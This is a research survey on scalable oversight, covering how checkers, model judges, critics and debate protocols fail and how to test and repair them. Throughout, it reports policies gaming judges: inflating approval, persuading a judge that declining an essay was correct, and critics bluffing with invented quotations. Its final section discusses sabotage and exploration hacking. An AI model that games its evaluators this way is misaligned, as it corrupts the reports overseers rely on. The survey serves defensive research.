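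Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If their false positive rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 9.8% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this joint rate to 8.2%, but halving each checker's false positive rate reduces it to 4.2%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1 and hardly changed how often both accepted a falsehood. Choosing an assistant from another developer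 is therefore a weak defence unless that assistant is also accurate.

Using the policy itself as the assistant could be worse. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were. A developer who upgrades the evaluators' assistant to the newest model may narrow the capability gap but add this problem.

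Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, which means more errors in total and more hurried reviewers. And a solution for a very advanced system might rest on arguments that no person can follow. Nobody can test that case directly, because nobody could supply the ground truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes substitutes, such as sandwiching-style tests or research problems solved after the model's training cutoff.

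Sandwiching uses novices checking a current model to stand in for experts checking a future one, so it assumes that errors depend mainly on the gap in ability between checker and model. If the checker's own accuracy matters more than the gap, the novices' failures show mainly that novices are poor checkers. The results are still useful as a warning, but a method that helps novices may not help experts.

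### Testing with adversaries of several strengths

Neither account can yet reliably predict the effect of a stronger policy, so a tester has to measure it. The grid that Zhou and colleagues used for model judges also works for people on a smaller scale, with four or five adversaries instead of 15. All the adversaries should attack the same questions with the same number of drafts and the same feedback, and evaluators should not know which adversary wrote an answer. If the stronger adversary also gets more drafts, the tester can't tell how much of its success comes from skill and how much from the extra drafts.

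The tester also needs a measure of each adversary's strength. Success on problems with known answers is better than a popularity ranking because it doesn't depend on human approval. The tester should also check that the adversary is actually trying at every strength, since a curve could flatten simply because newer models refuse more often. Engels and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of Wargames because it often refused to play.

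Here is a hypothetical result with four adversaries, equally spaced in capability, and 200 independent wrong answers from each. As in the earlier worked comparison, a pass requires the whole interval to lie below 25%.

| Adversary | Accepted | False positive rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 20 of 200 | 10% | 7% to 15% | Pass |
| Next | 28 of 200 | 14% | 10% to 19% | Pass |
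| Next | 40 of 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% | Fail |
| Strongest | 54 of 200 | 27% | 21% to 34% | Fail |

This takes about 270 hours of evaluators' time if an equal number of correct answers is mixed in and each verdict takes ten minutes. A tester who had used only the two weaker adversaries would have given the checker a pass.

For predicting the rate with stronger models, it's better to fit a straight line to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, than to the rate itself, because the prediction can then never exceed 100%. Here the log-odds rise by about 0.4 per step. The line predicts a false positive rate of 36% (interval 27% to 46%) for a model one step beyond the strongest adversary, and 45% (32% to 60%) for a model two steps beyond. At four steps, the interval is 43% to 82%, which is too wide to plan with.

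Even these intervals are optimistic, because they assume that the line stays straight. The tester can check this assumption on past data by leaving out the strongest adversary and predicting its result from the others. In this example, a line fitted to the three weaker adversaries predicts 27%, which matches the evaluators' actual result, though the interval for that prediction is 18% to 40%. Repeating this check with each new model builds a record of how far ahead the line predicts accurately. Until that record exists, the tester should extrapolate only one step ahead, and only to decide how much stronger the checker needs to be. The prediction can't justify skipping the test of the next model, because a line fitted below a threshold won't predict a jump above it.

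Testers can get some warning of a jump by reading the successful attacks. If every adversary succeeds with the same few tricks and the stronger ones carry them out better, the trend has a fair chance of continuing. If the strongest adversary succeeds with a kind of error that none of the others produced, as with the program that discards repeated values, a still stronger model may produce other new kinds, and the tester should distrust the trend line.

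Before the next model is trained on approval, it can serve as its own adversary. This is the most relevant test available, but it doesn't cover what the model learns during that training. In Wang's pairings, the false positive rate had moved 30% of the way to its maximum after 13 to 49 training steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 solutions. The developer should therefore pause training at intervals, sample the model's ordinary wrong answers, and have evaluators judge them alongside correct ones.

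The answer key needs more care as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors and mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the apparent ones. Wang had 300 accepted "wrong" answers re-examined, and 17 turned out to be correct answers that the automatic marking had misread. Of those 17, 12 came from the larger policy paired with the best judge. With a strong model, experts should re-mark the accepted errors before anyone concludes that the evaluators were fooled.

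## Strengthening the checker and testing it again

When too many wrong answers get past a checker, the developer has to repair it before training on its verdicts. The wrong answers it accepted often suggest how to repair it. If reviewers never tested the code on a list with repeated values, the developer can tell them to. If they gave up on code that was hard to follow, they may need more time, or an assistant that points out faults. But a repair that catches the known errors may miss new ones that a policy finds when training rewards it for getting past the repaired checker.

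Most of the evidence on this comes from model judges marking mathematics. Model judges can give many verdicts cheaply, and an answer key shows which ones are wrong. None of the training experiments below used human judges, so we don't know which of these fixes would help human judges, or how quickly a policy would learn to evade the fixes.

### Larger judges, stricter instructions and panels

Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows that some obvious repairs can fail badly. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Training made the answers it had accepted more likely and the ones it had rejected less likely. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low, and used a hidden answer key only to measure the results. The share of answers the model accepted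 rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen, so the inflation came from rewarding the model's own approval.

Zhou then showed the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own model (Qwen, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
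| Larger Qwen model (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel figures come from the most favourable of three runs, and the average across the three after training was 65%. Even in that run, the panel did little better than Llama alone. If the three judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted the same wrong answer only 47% of the time. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted many more.

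Panels do help against ordinary mistakes. A three-model panel accepted 16% of the wrong programs that nobody had optimised against a judge, compared with 26% for its strictest member. Zhou gives a proof of why optimisation reduces this advantage. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, then an answer that looks plausible enough to convince every judge will also pass any voting rule in which an extra approval never counts against the answer. The proof doesn't cover a judge that relies on something other than plausibility, such as running the program.

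*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures outside mathematics. The researchers trained policies on general requests, such as writing tasks, and used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, using a larger judge only delayed the exploitation. Judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, because the policies they trained scored very well by the gold standard.

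When the researchers then read the outputs, they found that one small policy had learned to decline the task and persuade the judge that declining was correct. The gold-standard judge's instructions already included rules against tricks from earlier runs, and adding rules against this trick did not stop it. The policy also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. A person would probably notice at once that the requested essay was missing. A stronger model judge is therefore a poor substitute for ground truth when testing a repair, because an error that fools the weaker judge may fool the stronger one too.

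Rewriting a judge's instructions may achieve little, even without much pressure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge of code quality, measured against expert labels for 54 repositories. Four rounds of refining the scoring guide did not improve the judge. The only improvement came from making it write its reasons before its score.

### Committing to an answer first

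The order of steps also mattered in Zhou's experiment. When Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

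The 1.2% comes from a sample of 128 questions, so it probably represents a single accepted error, but a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers, matching accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

With this rule, a wrong answer gets through only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge really does work independently, then

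$\text{false positive rate} \le 1 - \text{judge's own accuracy}$

where the accuracy is for the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of problems, so its ceiling was 7%. The rate of 71.9% under the plain instruction was about ten times higher, which shows that the policy's answer was influencing the judge's own solution. A tester can make the same comparison for any judge that claims to solve problems before marking them.

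The bound also shows why the repair depends on a judge that can do the task. If the judge solves 30% of problems, the bound is 70%, which is little protection. The real rate may be much lower if there are many possible wrong answers, because two solvers won't often make the same mistake. But on a question with two possible answers, every mistake matches. A judge that is right 60% of the time, both on questions the policy gets wrong and on those it gets right, would accept 40% of the wrong answers and reject 40% of the right ones. Those rejections are a serious problem when the policy is more capable than the judge, because training can't reward the policy for solving problems the judge gets wrong.

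Zhou's experiment largely avoided this difficulty. The policy had to answer without reasoning and was right only 20% of the time, while the judge could solve nearly every problem. The judge was in effect far more capable than the policy, the opposite of the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

The repair only partly worked on programming problems. Zhou selected the program that a judge rated highest out of 16, and measured how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests. Having the judge commit to a solution first cut this gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 points to 64 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Comparing programs is also harder than comparing numbers, since two correct programs can look quite different.

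Zhou also repeated the training on mathematics with the repaired checker as the reward. The repaired checker accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the original judge's false positive rate had risen to 89% on the same questions. The published upper bound on the repaired checker's false positive rate is 1%. But the 380 answers came from several runs on the same 128 questions, and if verdicts on the same question always agreed, the bound would be closer to 3%. The repair kept training from making the errors more convincing, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

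A human reviewer could do something similar by working out the medians of a few lists before opening the submitted program. This takes longer than reading the program, and it may not help people who couldn't do the task alone. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave their own probabilities before reading GPT-4's answers, but did no better than if they had accepted all of the answers.

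### Adding a critic

When the judge can't solve the problem, a more capable model can look for faults on its behalf. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. In the baseline, the judge saw only Flash's solution. In the debate version, Flash also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

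Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The gain of two percentage points is small, and the steadier judging probably matters more. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key, and the policy's accuracy fell after its peak. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the verdicts stayed about as reliable, and the policy kept its accuracy through many more training steps. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so it helps if training for too long does little harm.

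The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result looks more certain than it is because their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep training stable, so some of the steadiness could come from slower training.

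The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, critiques kept getting longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won on almost every problem. The researchers report that accuracy collapsed without a limit on length. They stopped this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even with the limit, the critic used capital letters and claimed that errors were irrefutable. A limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

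Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought the policy's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic. Two changes meant to fix the problem without a critic did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions let the policy exploit it faster, and making the policy set out its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

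Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with critics in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in its final turn. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

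Yet the policy's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than that of a policy trained without a critic. The training method probably explains this, since it compares eight attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above the average. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, the correct ones still score higher on average. The policy can therefore improve despite unfair rejections, unless the judge ends up rejecting everything, because then every attempt gets the same score.

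Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no reason to be honest and got the last word. They suggest penalising objections that the solver can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at once. They aren't sure that such fixes would make the method robust, because subtler failures may keep appearing. They used only one random seed and one set of problems, so their results can't show how common this behaviour is.

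A developer can test whether a critic is likely to help before training anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured a critic's effect on verdicts alone, using programming and logic problems and five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the false negative rate. In the other two, it made no significant difference to the quality of the judge's verdicts.

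The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Judges in the three successful pairs nearly always did their own checking. In the other two pairs, judges checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise its opinion instead. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so this does not explain why the critic helped in only three. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to measure. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

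A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument did not improve the verdicts. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge, a reply from the solver did help. These findings are compatible because there is more for a reply to correct when training has taught the critic to bluff.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) simulated training by choosing the solution the judge rated highest from up to 20. On programming problems, this lowered accuracy without a critic but not with one. Choosing the strongest critiques as well brought no measurable gain, but the main results come from 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from better critiques. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the policy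 was no better than no critic. An untrained critic may be good enough when the policy has searched only a little, but fall behind once training has adapted the policy to it.

### Replacing judgement with execution or proof

For some tasks, a computer can check the answers. In the median exercise, the developer could write a simple reference program and compare its results with the submitted program's on thousands of random lists. Like the judge in Zhou's experiment, the developer commits to an answer before a computer makes the comparison.

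This avoids the reviewer's habit of typing numbers in ascending order, but someone still has to decide how to generate the lists. Suppose each list has five whole numbers drawn from one to a million. Repeats will be very rare, so a program that wrongly discards them will probably pass. If the numbers run from one to ten, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and the same program will fail quickly.

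Mathematics allows a stricter check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is software that does this checking, and mathematicians have used such tools to verify the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, among others. A confident tone can't help a faulty proof get past Lean. But the software can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past bug in Lean's core logic and advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

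The larger gap is between the formal statement and what people wanted to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, says that a proof assistant can't guarantee that the statement means what the mathematician meant. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof would be valid. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

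Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, of 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, in a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code's headline theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever there was code would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

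Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. Hales lists a Navier–Stokes theorem among those that have a formal proof. These claims are consistent because a valid formal proof establishes the formal statement even if the written argument is different. But a developer who rewards a model for a proof that passes Lean can't conclude from this that the model's English explanation is sound.

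People therefore still have to check the statement, which is usually much easier than checking a long proof. The developer should settle the statement before the policy starts, because a policy that can write its own statement may be rewarded for proving something easier. Testers can also measure how well people check statements by mixing correct formal statements with ones that lack a condition and counting how many faulty ones the reviewers accept.

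Running code and checking proofs can verify only part of what developers want from a model. A test can show that code works but not that other people will be able to maintain it, and no proof can settle whether a research plan is worth pursuing. The developer can have machines check what they can and people judge the rest, but should then test the people on the part they judge. Their false positive rate on whole programs is weak evidence of how well they judge maintainability.

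### The retest rule

Repairing a checker changes it, so results for the old version no longer apply. Replaying the old attacks only shows whether the repair stops those attacks. The developer should therefore optimise a new adversary against the repaired checker, giving it at least as many attempts and as much feedback as the previous adversary had.

In the earlier example, evaluators accepted 70 of an adversary's 200 wrong answers, and 50 of those 70 exploited the same error. Suppose new instructions eliminate that error.

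| Test of the repaired checker | Accepted | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 answers again | 20 of 200 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| Fresh adversary, optimised against the new instructions | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

If passing requires the whole interval to lie below 25%, the checker clearly passes on the replay but clearly fails against the fresh adversary. These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues' judge failed in much the same way when a policy got past rules written to stop earlier tricks.

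A fresh adversary should start from a model that has not trained against the old checker, because otherwise it may keep trying variations on tricks that no longer work. A second adversary that continues from the old attacks is also worth running, since a small change may get around a narrow repair. The test should use new questions, and it should include correct answers so that the tester can detect a failure like the one Wells and colleagues found, in which the judge accepted fewer and fewer correct solutions.

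A checker that is retested many times can also pass by luck, even with new questions each time. If a checker that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and none of the repairs improves it, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the risk per test must be about 0.5%. Bounding the false positive rate at 1% then takes roughly 530 clean attempts per test instead of 300.

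Before paying for a full training run, testers can try the repaired checker against best-of-n selection. In Arcadia's version, generating the solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per question, and the researchers could vary how hard each side searched without generating them again. If the checker fails, testers have good reason to go back to the repair. Passing is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can find behaviour that the starting model would almost never produce, and can teach the model to reuse a trick from one question on another.

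Repairing the checker and then optimising against it again does seem to help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and optimised a policy against it. Exploitation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds gave the best results. Restarting the policy from its original version was also a safe choice, whereas policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from bad behaviour learned there.

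The models were small, and a larger reward model provided the labels in place of humans, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Human evaluators may repeat the same mistake in every round, so before retraining on new human labels, the developer should check a sample of those labels against ground truth, especially for the kinds of answer that wrongly passed last time.

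## Protocols that allow for errors nobody has located

Some of a checker's errors will probably remain unfound, however often a developer repairs and retests it. The developer can instead design the training so that a limited number of human errors can't decide the outcome. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sketches a debate protocol that works this way. The developer has to assume a limit on how often people are wrong, but doesn't have to know which questions they get wrong. The sketch is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

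### A limit on human error

Theories of debate start from a procedure that would give a safe answer but takes far too long to run. To check that a large program works, for example, the procedure might split that claim into claims about the program's parts, split those again, and ask a person about each of the smallest claims. A debate follows only one disputed branch, so the person answers far fewer questions. The theories model this person as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer.

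Collecting more answers removes random errors but not systematic ones, so a procedure that would be safe with perfect or merely noisy answers may be unsafe with real people. Irving therefore adds an assumption. For questions $x$ drawn from some distribution $\mu$,

$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}(\text{people answer } x \text{ wrongly}) \le \varepsilon$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, people get at most one question in a hundred wrong. Those errors can be on any of the questions, and they can be related. Irving leaves errors in known places to other methods.

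### Letting the critic overwrite answers

In Irving's debate, a proposer argues that a statement is true and a critic tries to refute it. The critic chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. When the debate calls for a person's answer to one of these questions, the critic may replace it with any answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that holds despite errors on any such set.

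This protects against real errors because the critic could choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct each answer. A proposer who can win whatever the critic chooses would also win with every human error corrected. The statement must then be true, provided that the original procedure is reliable when it gets correct answers.

Suppose $\mu$ consists of 10,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so the critic can overwrite 100 answers.

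| What the claim rests on | Answers the critic must change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | Fails |
| 500 answers, which must all be favourable | 1 | Fails |
| A majority of 500 answers, 260 of them favourable | 10 | Fails |
| A majority of 500 answers, 400 of them favourable | 150 | Survives |

In the last case, 300 of the 500 answers remain favourable after the critic has used its whole allowance. The answers must be to different questions, because if 400 people answered the same question, the critic would only have to overwrite one question. A drawback of the rule is that the proposer can't win with the claim that rests on a single answer, even if it is true.

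### Which questions the limit applies to

We can conclude little from the protocol until someone specifies $\mu$, and Irving considers two candidates. One is the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters bring to people at the end of their debates. People could be right on 99% of natural questions and wrong on nearly all induced ones, if the debaters learn to steer towards the remaining 1%.

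If training makes no question more than $K$ times as common as it naturally is, the human error rate in debates is at most $K\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a tenfold increase allows an error rate of up to 10%, and a hundredfold increase allows people to be wrong every time. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, training multiplied the odds of one behaviour by about 22,000, so a developer can't assume that $K$ will be small.

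Irving points out that the induced distribution has one advantage, which is that the developer always knows it from the behaviour of the trained debaters, whereas nobody may know the natural distribution. In both cases, the limit on human error is still an assumption. A developer could test it by pausing training, collecting the questions that reach people, and comparing the answers people give with those from a better source. But more training changes the questions, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

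Experiments can also imitate what debaters might do. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes one that adds rhetorical strategies to debates with known answers to examine whether the rhetoric gives one side an advantage. This test comes closer to debate conditions than ordinary questions do, though training might find rhetoric that the researchers never tried. The paper also notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

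Evaluators' error rate may also vary on the same question. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley argues that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that their skill and the difficulty of the task matter too. A limit on the error rate measured with rested evaluators may therefore not hold for tired or rushed ones.

### Recording the critic's choices

The critic has to commit to its set of questions, or it could simply overwrite whatever answer turned out to matter. But it can't write the set down as a list. Even if questions were only 100 bits long, there would be about $10^{30}$ of them. Irving's solution is to save a snapshot of the critic, nicknamed Cliff, and let the snapshot decide:

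1. The developer gives the debaters the question and saves the critic's current state.
2. The developer draws questions from $\mu$ and asks the snapshot which ones it would reject, to check that it doesn't reject too many.
3. The debate begins. When it needs a person's answer, the snapshot decides whether the critic may overwrite it.

The snapshot returns to its saved state after each question, so earlier questions can't affect its decisions. The check in the second step needs no human answers or ground truth, so the developer can run it on a large sample, but only if they know $\mu$ well enough to draw from it.

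Both debaters can predict the snapshot's decisions. In the majority example, the proposer can therefore tell which 100 answers could be overwritten and claim only the 300 that will remain. If it also counted any of the 100 as favourable, the critic could win by pointing to one that was overwritten.

The snapshot has to judge questions without having followed the debate that led to them, so the critic must have worked out in advance which answers would matter. Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard. It might help to build up the choices during the debate and give each branch of the argument part of the allowance. But different branches can depend on the same question, and if the critic overwrites the answer in one branch but not another, the debate treats the same human answer as both right and wrong. Irving doesn't know how to solve this.

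A realistic critic also has limited computing power, so it can choose only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently, and the questions humans get wrong may not form such a set. The developer doesn't have to locate the errors, but the critic has to find either those errors or another set of questions that defeats a false argument. Irving suspects that a useful guarantee is still possible with limited debaters, but isn't confident.

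### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, another commenter on Irving's post, asked how anyone could check $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which provides some evidence about $\varepsilon$ if the developer also knows $\mu$. Otherwise, he suggested, the developer could raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little.

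The first answer covers only questions that extra effort can settle. The second limits how much the critic may overwrite, but that limit doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. If useful work stops when the limit reaches 2%, and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the developer would choose a limit below 2%, and some false claims could still win. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

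Dai also asked which questions have arguments that can survive the critic's changes, and gave a pessimistic analogy. In it, the person is replaced by an imaginary device that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible answers about programs, so the critic can overwrite them all. The proposer therefore loses, even though the device is never wrong, unless it can settle the question without the device.

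Irving's reply doesn't address this analogy, which is a serious problem for the natural distribution. The majority argument in the table survives only because its 500 questions make up 5% of $\mu$. If $\mu$ contained a million equally common questions, the critic could overwrite 1% of the answers, or 10,000, including all 500. Hardly any real argument will use more than 1% of all the questions people normally encounter. Measuring the error share within each argument would avoid the problem, but it requires the stronger assumption that people are mostly right in every argument, not just on average.

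### Robustness within a single argument

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) measures errors in this narrower way. It calls a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if the result stays the same whenever at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers used are wrong. The argument with 400 favourable answers out of 500 can tolerate errors in just under 30% of the 500.

Such a computation doesn't need a second debater. A single untrusted model reports the answers that people would give, and people check a random sample of the reports. If the model must misreport at least 30% of the answers to change the result, ten random checks have about a 3% chance of missing every false report. In the full protocol, the model must also prove that it asked the right questions. The checks can't detect answers that people themselves get wrong, but the result is still correct if human errors and undetected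 false reports together stay within the tolerated share.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rewording questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods work best when errors are random. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so 400 rewordings of a question may produce the same mistake 400 times.

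In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest proposer splits a claim so that neither debater can find the false piece, even if both know there is one. For example, it might claim that a large number is prime because none of several ranges contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding which range contains a factor may take far too long. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the critic assign a probability to each piece instead of identifying the false one. The proposer then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. An honest proposer is sure of winning only with a stable argument, where small errors in the pieces have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

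*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes stability an explicit rule. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the proposer says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has at least about a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one. If the proposer says that only 50 do, a single wrong paper is enough to make the claim false, and the critic's chance can be as low as one in 50.

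In general, the critic gives each piece a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that any set of pieces whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The critic uses the weights with the smallest sum, and that sum is the argument's sensitivity, $\rho$. The critic then picks piece $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the conclusion is wrong, the false pieces form such a set, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The sensitivity is about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 for the 50 papers. A proposer loses immediately if the argument's $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit.

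A debate with $d$ levels has at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of exposing a false claim. With 99 pieces at each of three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 questions. If $\rho$ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the false claim, so about 190 debates are enough to expose it with 95% probability. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking people questions and reading their answers can do substantially better.

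However, this result treats the person's final answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of stability is equivalent to a limit on $\rho$, which gives a rough idea of how accurate people would have to be. If each piece has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are related. Over three levels with a $\rho$ of 4, the limit becomes $64\varepsilon$. To guarantee an error rate below 5%, people would have to be wrong on fewer than about 0.08% of the final questions. That is a very demanding standard, even though these questions should be much easier than judging a whole answer.

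*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of checks further. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge can settle a question about a million bits of input by reading about 20 bits. The paper leaves open how consulting people about their values would change this number. Nobody has shown how to combine Irving's overwrite rule with prover-estimator debate either, since UK AISI lists as an open problem whether the estimator can block questions that exploit human bias.

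### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system can be used safely for a given purpose. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by falsifying results. Its four main claims are that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies, that with those strategies the agent is rarely wrong, that continued training keeps its error rate low during use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

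The second claim depends on human judgement. A model imitates the human judge, so Buhl and colleagues need to bound both how far people systematically depart from the truth and how far the model systematically departs from people. They expect random errors to cancel out during training. Researchers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare people's verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the error would have to be. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased, as Irving's overwrite rule tries to do.

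The first claim assumes that training finds the best arguments. That assumption could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. The overwrite rule is especially vulnerable because if the critic never selects the questions that people get wrong, the human errors stay in place and the proposer can win with false claims. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, but say that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further against it. A sharp drop in the proposer's reward would mean that the critic had not been doing its best. Without a sharp drop, the critic may have been doing its best, or the extra training may also have failed to find the winning objection.

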